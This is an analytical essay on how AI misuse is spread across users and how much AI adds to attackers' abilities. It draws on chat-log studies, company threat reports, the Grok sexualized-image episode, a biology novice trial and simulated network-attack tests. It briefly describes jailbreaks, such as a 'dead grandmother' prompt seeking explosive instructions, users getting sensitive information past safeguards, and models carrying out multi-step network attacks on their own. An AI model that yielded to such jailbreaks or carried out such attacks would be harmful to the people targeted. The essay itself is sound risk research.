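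Both ends of the range could still be wrong. p could exceed the homicide rate, because someone who could never stab a person might be able to release a virus and walk away. It could also be well below 1 in 100 million if the harm would end civilization, because even a suicide bomber usually wants some cause or community to survive. Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million could not be deterred falls inside the range. Sotos thought a million virus engineers would have to stay below a rate of one in a billion, which is a tenth of the range's lower end.

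With these values, N × p gives the expected number of attempts per year:

| People with access (N) | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

If a million people have access to a capability, the expected number of catastrophes depends heavily on p, the chance that any one of them attempts mass harm in a given year. Depending on p, they might make anywhere from ten attempts a year to one a century. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a catastrophe would occur on average every 100 years at the high end and every 100,000 years at the low end. If half succeed, there would be five a year at the high end and one every 200 years at the low end. Two reasonable people could therefore choose different values of p from this range and disagree about whether to restrict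 the same capability.

The uncertainty about p matters less in the other two rows. Among a billion people, even the lowest p leads to ten attempts a year, so the danger depends mostly on how likely they are to succeed. If half succeed, the capability is far too dangerous to give to everyone. Among a thousand people, even the highest p leads to only one attempt per century, provided that those people are no more likely than average to attempt harm.

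Better vetting would lower p among those who get access, but the Swedish figures suggest a limit to how much. If willingness to cause mass harm were as concentrated as convictions for violence, a perfect screen that excluded the worst 1% of people would remove 63% of the risk, a little less than a threefold reduction. Willingness may be much more concentrated than that, in which case a perfect screen would do far better. But real screens aren't perfect, whereas limiting the number of people with access helps even if nobody can tell who is dangerous.

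## How is misuse spread across the users of AI systems?

AI companies and some researchers can see what people ask a model to do, so their records should be a better guide to misuse than surveys or laboratory games. But people who cite these records often confuse three figures: the share of users who misuse a system at all, the share of misuse that comes from the heaviest misusers, and the share of harm that comes from the worst cases.

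Imagine a service with a million users. Over a year, 10,000 of them (1%) misuse it, and the 100 who misuse it most often make half of all the harmful requests. Another misuser makes only 20 harmful requests but uses the answers to do more damage than everyone else combined. Closing the 100 accounts would halve the number of harmful requests but would not prevent most of the harm.

Swedish conviction records show how concentrated violent offending is across a whole population. Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for AI misuse. Anyone who wants them has to piece them together from chat logs, company reports and news coverage, and evidence is scarcest on harm.

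### What people ask chatbots for

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Users needed no account but had to agree to let the researchers publish what they wrote. A second log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) audited its 777,453 English conversations. Other collections consist of chats that users chose to make public. These include ShareGPT, the set described in *ShareChat* (2025), and 13,455 conversations that the AI security company Knostic gathered from the web.

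| Collection | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 6.05% |
| WildChat | User messages flagged by that tool or by a second one | 10.46% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (English) | User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.65% |
| ShareGPT | User messages flagged by OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.16% |
| ShareChat | Conversations with toxic user content, by various methods | 6.8% to 9.7% |
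| Knostic's collection | Conversations with sensitive or rule-breaking content | 0.94% |

At least one of two tools flagged one in ten WildChat messages, but not all of these were harmful. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, a category that can include harmless material such as erotic stories about fictional adults. The other messages it flagged make up about 0.7% of all messages, and some of those are presumably violent fiction or angry outbursts. The second tool, Detoxify, flagged many messages partly because the researchers set a low threshold. Only 3.73% of messages were flagged by both tools.

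These tools also miss misuse. A request for a courteous letter from a bank contains nothing that a toxicity filter would detect, even if the user plans to defraud pensioners with it. Zeng and colleagues studied the slightly different problem of insults, threats and pressure aimed at the chatbot. They read 29 messages that neither of their two detectors had flagged and found four that at least one should have caught. The true share of misuse could therefore be higher than the flagged share.

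The same OpenAI tool flagged nearly 40 times as large a share of messages in WildChat as in ShareGPT, probably because of who wrote the messages and why they are public. WildChat was free and anonymous, and Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) suggest in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that this may have attracted people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. ShareGPT contains only conversations that users chose to share. Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their figures as base rates for chatbots in general, because visitors to Chatbot Arena come to test and compare models.

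Knostic's figure of 0.94% is the basis for the headline *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*. In that article, Aharon writes that the results challenge the idea that people mostly misuse AI. The study itself, *An Analysis of the Uses and Risks of Large Language Models* (Aharon, 2025), is more careful. It found 49 conversations about violence, the vast majority of them historical or scientific, and 32 about illegal activity, many of them hypothetical. It found a single jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its rules, in which the user addressed the chatbot as a dead grandmother and asked her how to make an explosive.

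Aharon suggests that people censor themselves when others might read their writing, and that private conversations may well be worse. That explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the 99% figure mostly reflects what people are willing to publish. The headline includes the words "publicly shared", but readers could easily miss how much they matter.

ShareChat also consists of shared conversations, yet its rate is at least seven times Knostic's, probably because a toxicity detector responds to rudeness, whereas Knostic looked for breaches of a chatbot's rules. ShareChat's rate also varied by chatbot, at about 3% to 4% for Perplexity users and 11% to 13% for Grok users.

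### A few heavy users

The logs give some indication of how concentrated misuse is. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven jailbreaks that circulate online and found 9,845 uses. The user counts for the seven add up to 1,297, which probably includes some people more than once, so at most 0.6% of the roughly 205,000 internet addresses in the data used any of them. Those that did used them about eight times or more on average. The most popular prompt was used 3,903 times from only 211 addresses, or about 18 times each.

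Zeng and colleagues found similar repetition in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Their detector flagged 6,403 jailbreak attempts, which contained only 2,199 different texts. One well-known template accounted for 191 of them. They did not count users, so they could not tell whether one person had pasted the same text 50 times or 50 people had found it on the same forum.

Fiction in WildChat is much more concentrated. Gupta and colleagues found that 34% of its English conversations asked for stories, role play or other fiction, and that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. They estimate that WildChat had about 10,000 distinct users, so the 2% would be at most about 200 people. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

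This matters for misuse because 71% of the English conversations labelled toxic in WildChat were also fiction. A small number of prolific writers may be responsible for much of what the filters flagged, and the share of users who write flagged messages could be far below the share of messages flagged, but nobody has checked this directly. Heavy users of fiction may be harmless. One asked more than 30 times for versions of a story in which a news editor travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage.

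Counting users by internet address is also unreliable. Several people can share an address, and one person can write from home, a café and a library. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same area that sent very similar prompts, which could wrongly combine people who had copied the same template. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compares WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Copilot, treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution for this reason.

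People who want to provoke a model also seem to gather around certain models. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations in which OpenAI's tool flagged the user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for a small open model called fastchat-t5-3b. Users' reactions to the models' replies can't fully explain this range, because the rate varied more in opening messages, before the model had replied, than in later ones. It varied about 36-fold between models in opening messages, or about 15-fold after Zeng and colleagues removed duplicates, and about sevenfold in later messages. Zeng and colleagues can't say whether hostile users picked those models or just wrote to them differently. In either case, a company whose strict model attracts few misusers can't infer much from that about how many there are elsewhere.

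### The accounts that Anthropic banned for cyberattacks

Chat logs contain very little serious crime that a filter can recognise. The main sources of information about serious crime are the AI companies, which investigate suspicious customers and publish some of their findings. The largest such analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

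Guru and colleagues included only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for this that year, the ones they knew enough about to classify what the user had done. An account that Anthropic closed after one suspicious request would probably not qualify, so the sample leans towards people who did a lot before anyone stopped them. Guru and colleagues also did not say how many accounts Anthropic has in total, so readers cannot work out what share of users the 832 represent.

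Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Anthropic adds them instead. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced person who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces software that could spread by itself. Multiplying would give this case a score of zero because the person had no malicious intent, but the company would still want to know about it.

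The average score was 46.8. Guru and colleagues say that the score measures how concerning a case is, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also cannot be used to measure how concentrated the harm was, because two scores of 50 do not add up to the same harm as one score of 100. The maximum score is 100, only about twice the average, whereas one attack can do thousands of times as much damage as another.

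The share of the accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to users who had moved from preparing attacks to working inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A share can also rise because the sample contains fewer low-risk accounts, for instance if investigators spend less time documenting minor cases. The change is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't measure how much serious misuse increased.

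Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in the other components. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 different attack techniques and the most skilled about 20.

This makes it harder to identify dangerous users by their apparent expertise. But the correlation comes from accounts that Anthropic had already caught, which could make the link between skill and risk look weaker than it is. If investigators notice people who are either unusually skilled or doing something unusually harmful, the data will lack unskilled people doing minor things, who would provide much of the evidence that low skill and low risk go together. It will also lack very skilled attackers who hid well enough to avoid a ban.

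How people used the model was more informative. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4. The most dangerous case was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and gave the maximum score of 100. The attackers used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The attackers stood out because they had built a system in which the model carried out successive stages of the attack by itself.

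### Spies, students and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. The people behind the main cyber cases had little in common.

| Who | Apparent aim | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operators linked to state espionage | Military and diplomatic secrets, mostly about Ukraine | More than 20 organisations targeted |
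| Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Stealing data and demanding money | One break-in reached the data of about 200 of a software company's customers |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage and finding unknown software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted |
| A Russian-speaking criminal group or individual | Money, then access to an unreleased Claude model | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
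| A French-speaking activist working alone | Exposing people linked to a political movement | 42 targets, at least 14 of them broken into |

Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They show that a single activist can now break into 14 organisations with a model's help, but not how many other activists tried and failed. Anthropic also claims that small criminal groups now differ from state-sponsored ones mainly in intent rather than sophistication. A collection of notable successes is weak evidence for that, because failed attempts by unsophisticated people would not have been notable.

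The cases suggest that harm is very unevenly distributed. In one intrusion, the Russian operators took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A ShinyHunters affiliate gained access to the data of thousands of organisations through one supplier. Someone who used Claude to write malicious software but never deployed it would have harmed nobody, but might still be counted as one account in the same statistics.

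A single customer can also be responsible for a lot of misuse that does little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news websites, along with a network of fake social media accounts to promote them. Anthropic found little sign that real people read most of this content.

Some of these cases also suggest that the number of accounts may not be a good measure of the number of misusers. Someone in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so counting accounts would have recorded 29 misusers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense. Closing the account in that case would have punished the victim of the theft.

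In its October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said it had exposed more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to check whether something is a scam up to three times as often as others use it to create one.

This ratio is encouraging about users as a whole, but it does not mean that ChatGPT prevents three scams for each one it helps with. A person who checks a suspicious message protects one potential victim, usually themselves, while a scammer can send the same text to 10,000 people. The ratio also compares requests that are easy to recognise with requests that scammers have good reason to disguise. It doesn't show how common scams are among all uses, since three to one could be three million to one million or 300 to 100.

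### Undressing strangers on X

In the last days of 2025, the social media platform X made one kind of misuse almost effortless, whereas hacking a company still takes effort and can lead to prison. Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on X, which Musk also owns. The Independent reports that on 29 December users got a feature that let them alter real photographs, for instance by removing someone's clothes. They could ask for this in a post, and Grok published the result.

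Use of Grok's image feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted an AI picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. Both figures include harmless images.

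There are two estimates of how many were not harmless:

- Conger and colleagues, for the *New York Times*, used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some of them by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which implies about three million. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, or more than 23,000 in total.

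The CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. Its definition is also broad enough to count a picture of someone in swimwear. A sample of 20,000 is large enough to make the 65% precise, so the main uncertainty is what kind of pictures they were. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented. Some users presumably asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk apparently had. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but neither side is neutral about the other. The *New York Times* figure is a useful check because it comes from a separate analysis.

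Neither estimate includes the number of people who made the requests. On the CCDH's figure, there were about three million people if each asked for one image, or 30,000 if they averaged 100 each. The first would mean that wanting such images is common, and the second that a small group made many requests each. Without a count of requesters, we can't tell from the Grok episode what share of users misuse such a tool, although it is the clearest case of misuse on a very large scale.

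X then limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), which significantly reduced the number of images. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that on 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. Conger and colleagues found that Grok afterwards ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to generate sexual images in private. By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online.

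The people on X were much the same in the second week of January as in the last week of December, so a sudden change in their character can't explain the rise and fall. The tool had become easier to use, and then harder. Musk's post and the sight of other people doing it must have helped too, but everything happened within about two days, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The limit on 9 January raised the price, and paying customers are also easier to trace.

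In the joy-of-destruction game, students destroyed far more of each other's money when they could hide what they had done. Many Grok users, however, made their requests in public under visible account names, although some of those names were probably pseudonyms. People may care less about being seen than about facing consequences, and in early January Grok users had little reason to expect any.

### Making deepfakes at home

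People were already using AI to make sexual images of others before Grok made the practice public. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, reports that people with no technical skill can now make a sexual image of somebody from a single photograph. The best-known earlier targets were famous. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's users targeted actresses and musicians, but also women who appeared to be ordinary users of X.

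*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 models that people can download and run themselves and that were designed to produce images of identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since late 2022. The download count doesn't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made, since one enthusiast can collect hundreds of models and never use most of them. Not every image is sexual, either. Even so, a handful of determined offenders are unlikely to account for almost 15 million downloads.

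*It Takes a Forum* (2026) classified 282,154 posts from 4chan discussions of this kind of image. People who make images wrote 80,856 of the posts, people asking for images wrote 9,780, and people giving instructions wrote 3,659. A post could fall into more than one group, and most were just conversation. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to generate images independently. Many participants want to make the images themselves, so this is not mainly a market in which a few skilled people serve many customers.

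Far fewer people seem to have used AI for serious attacks, and they are a more varied group, with motives ranging from espionage and extortion to politics. Two networks a month and 832 documented accounts in a year are small numbers compared with millions of images in nine days. The numbers may be small because few people want to break into a government agency, and because doing so is still a lot of work, even with a model's help, and can lead to prison. The Grok episode is a reason not to rely too heavily on the first explanation, since until late December the number of people who wanted to undress strangers on X would also have looked small.

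### Cases that nobody detects

"Rare" here means rarely documented. If Claude had 20 million users, a number chosen only for illustration, the 832 accounts would be about one user in 24,000. If Anthropic documented only one serious offender in 100, the true figure would be about one in 240. Neither figure is implausible on the published evidence, but breaking into computers would seem a very unusual crime at the lower rate and a fairly ordinary one at the higher.

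Misuse also looks more concentrated than it is, because heavy misusers are easier to catch. Suppose that 10,000 people each make one harmful request and 100 people make 100 each, so each group is responsible for half of the misuse. If the provider has a 5% chance of noticing each request, it will catch about 500 of the 10,000 and 99 of the 100. Among the accounts it catches, the heavy users will be responsible for about 95% of the misuse. The provider might reasonably conclude that it has a small problem with a few bad customers, even though half of the harmful requests come from a group it has mostly failed to notice.

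Anthropic says it found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. That could mean the safeguards on those models worked, criminals found the weaker models good enough, or the people who misused the strongest ones avoided detection. No such records exist for open-weight models. The evidence on deepfakes comes from downloads and forum posts, and someone planning something worse would have less reason to post about it.

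These sources don't help much in estimating p for mass harm, since stealing data and humiliating strangers are very different from trying to kill thousands of people. They also include only misuse that was frequent or open enough for someone to notice. Someone planning an attack who needed a model's help only once could leave behind a single ordinary-looking conversation, and the provider might not find it until after the attack.

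## How much does AI add to what an attacker can already do?

Restricting a model can only prevent the danger that the model adds to what attackers could do without it. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s₀ without the model and s₁ with it. In the formula from the argument from numbers, taking the model away from everyone prevents N × p × (s₁ − s₀) catastrophes a year. If s₀ and s₁ are equal, it prevents none, however many people want to do harm. The calculation leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because the model makes it easy, so it may understate the benefit of restriction.

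Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, but a ratio means little without the attacker's chance of success before using the model. Suppose attackers make one attempt a year. If a model doubles the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, it adds on average one catastrophe every 10,000 years. If it doubles the chance from 10% to 20%, it adds one every ten years.

### Marginal risk in six steps

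*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging how much open-weight models add to existing risks. It adapts the method from how computer security specialists analyse threats.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state would work differently.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
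3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little. The comparison can also be with a hosted model, whose safeguards may be easy to get round.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
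6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because the models were much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop and many ran on an ordinary laptop. They found that the added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low. Attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models.

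They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong.

This finding of thin evidence applied to the models of early 2024. The reassuring result on software flaws also depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The evidence has remained patchy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

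The choice of baseline can also mislead. If developers compare each model only with the one before, ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% will all look minor, although together they multiply it by 2.6. Comparing every model with a search engine avoids this problem, so it is the better way to judge how dangerous AI has become. But it can't show what restricting one model would achieve when equally good ones are freely available, so someone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to compare it with those alternatives.

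### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Very few cases show what a group could do with biology before AI. The most useful is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had the intent and the resources to make biological weapons but failed. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people, used the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the fullest account. It draws on extensive interviews, some with members on death row, according to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, compared chemical and biological weapons at the launch. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that a trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

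Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how they developed. Secrecy handicaps any such group, because its members can't ask a university microbiologist why their cultures keep dying.

But the same leaders ran both programmes with the same secrecy, and the chemical one killed people. Hierarchy and secrecy therefore can't fully explain the biological programme's failure, which seems to strengthen Danzig's point about hands-on skill. However, the two programmes had different staff, and much of the account relies on prisoners' memories of events long past.

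A language model might partly replace the outside expert whom a secret group can't consult, at least if nobody is monitoring the conversation, but it can't replace hands-on practice. How much it would have helped Aum depends on whether the group's members mainly lacked advice or practice. Researchers have since tried to separate the effects of the two in a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 beginners

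*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

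Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

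Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

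After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made success somewhat less likely, made no difference, or more than doubled the likelihood, though they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

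The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With the numbers they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The study's conditions were also easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably do worse. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might use the models better, since two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, however, so using the models more would probably not have changed the result by itself.

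### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with researchers from RAND, examined what the models had told people in the trial and found a cause for the result other than a lack of hands-on skill. Many people had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier.

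In the DNA task, 60 people with AI got as far as requesting materials, and 12 finished. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and another four chose the wrong method. The other 29 were trying something that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. In the original analysis, most people seemed to have failed at the bench, because 56 were counted as having requested the right pieces even though many had also requested wrong ones.

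If the other 31 had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who had the right pieces may also have been the most able. It still suggests that wrong answers caused a substantial part of the failure, and developers can fix wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers have not shown that people who get the better advice succeed in the laboratory.

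In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, argue that the skill barrier is lower than people think. They distinguish routine laboratory work from expert judgement. A beginner can learn to handle a pipette in days with supervision, or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the routine skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

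The trial partly supports them. Growing cells was supposed to depend on skills that people learn from a mentor, and more than half of the internet group managed it without one. But only about one participant in 17 completed all three core tasks, even in a well-stocked laboratory. Their argument also depends on the claim that the simplest route requires only the basics, and nobody can safely publish a full demonstration of that.

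Experts had expected the models to help much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual result, at 40% and 30%.

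Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the result. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold difference in success roughly doubled their original estimate. The increase may have been limited partly because the estimate includes laboratory accidents, which would happen with or without a chatbot.

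They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. But they had just been wrong by a factor of five, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those models.

### High scores on biology tests

Models do far better on written tests than the trial might suggest. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks that combine biology and software, such as programming a laboratory robot. The leading models match or exceed human experts on these tasks, excluding cases in which a model refused.

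AI also helps beginners a lot with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. About 90% of those using AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the beginners' accuracy at roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it, so they still got most answers wrong.

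Hong and colleagues suggest that good test scores did not carry over to lab work because experts write the test questions, in technical language and with the relevant facts included. A beginner with a dish of dying cells has to work out what to ask and notice if the answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

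In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors says such tests used to be more useful. When models scored below experts, developers could argue that the models were unlikely to be dangerous. Now that models score above experts, the tests can neither rule out danger nor demonstrate it. He proposes running large trials about twice a year. His trial cost $1.9 million, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

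In the meantime developers have to make judgements on less direct evidence. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its strongest models had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and no outsider can check its judgements against a published trial. But the CB-1 judgement is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest, committing it to safeguards that annoy paying customers.

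### When the model carries out the attack

In computer security, a model can carry out an attack, not only explain how. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a later version completed it in six of ten in May. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large almost one time in five if the two versions were equally good. But in the institute's December results, two OpenAI models took over another simulated network in every completed run, which makes it hard to attribute the trend to luck.

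With so many steps, small gains in reliability have large effects. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that passed each one 90% of the time would finish the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 96% per step it would finish about 30% of the time, and at 98% about half the time. Successive models can therefore look harmless on such a test for a long time and then improve very quickly.

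An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. A model that succeeds three times in ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder, but the attacker can move on to another company.

The institute's tests measured what the model can do alone, not its uplift, which is how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. The two are nearly the same for a complete beginner, who could not have carried out the attack without the model. Even an experienced team could use it to attack more targets at once.

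In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale and one that none of its earlier models had reached. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues had estimated that open models added little to an attacker's ability to find software flaws. Neither the rating nor the simulations directly refute that narrow estimate, but they do undermine the researchers' assumption that better models would leave the balance between attack and defence much the same. The researchers also cited the lack of known malicious use, a reason that has weakened now that Anthropic has documented hundreds of accounts banned for cyberattacks.

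| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A model can do much of it alone | People have to do the physical work |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Usually small | Often weeks of work and new materials |
| Most direct evidence | Models attacking simulated networks | A trial with beginners and mid-2025 models |
| Developer's judgement in 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is Critical | Anthropic: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not |
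| Worst plausible harm | Very costly, mostly recoverable | Possibly millions of deaths |

The evidence for uplift is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where a single attack is less likely to kill many people. An attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill, but breaking into a company's network is usually far from catastrophic. With a pathogen that spreads by itself, one successful attack could be enough to cause mass deaths.

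The physical barrier in biology may not last. If models can program laboratory robots as well as experts can, software could take over more of the work now done by hand, which would make biology more like computing. But Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent.

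### Beginners and experts

Helping experts could be as dangerous as helping beginners, even if the uplift looks much smaller. Most of the public argument is about beginners because there are so many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes beginners ten times as likely to succeed, from one in a million to one in 100,000, and only doubles experts' chances, from 5% to 10%. If there are 100 million beginners and 10,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group tries in a given year, the uplift for beginners adds about 0.0009 catastrophes a year and the uplift for experts adds about 0.0005. With slightly different guesses, the uplift for experts would add more.

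Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, thinks experts are the more immediate concern. She says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a *Guardian* report, that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Trained people can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers, which the beginners in the trial struggled to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may also gain more than complete beginners, and that specialists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

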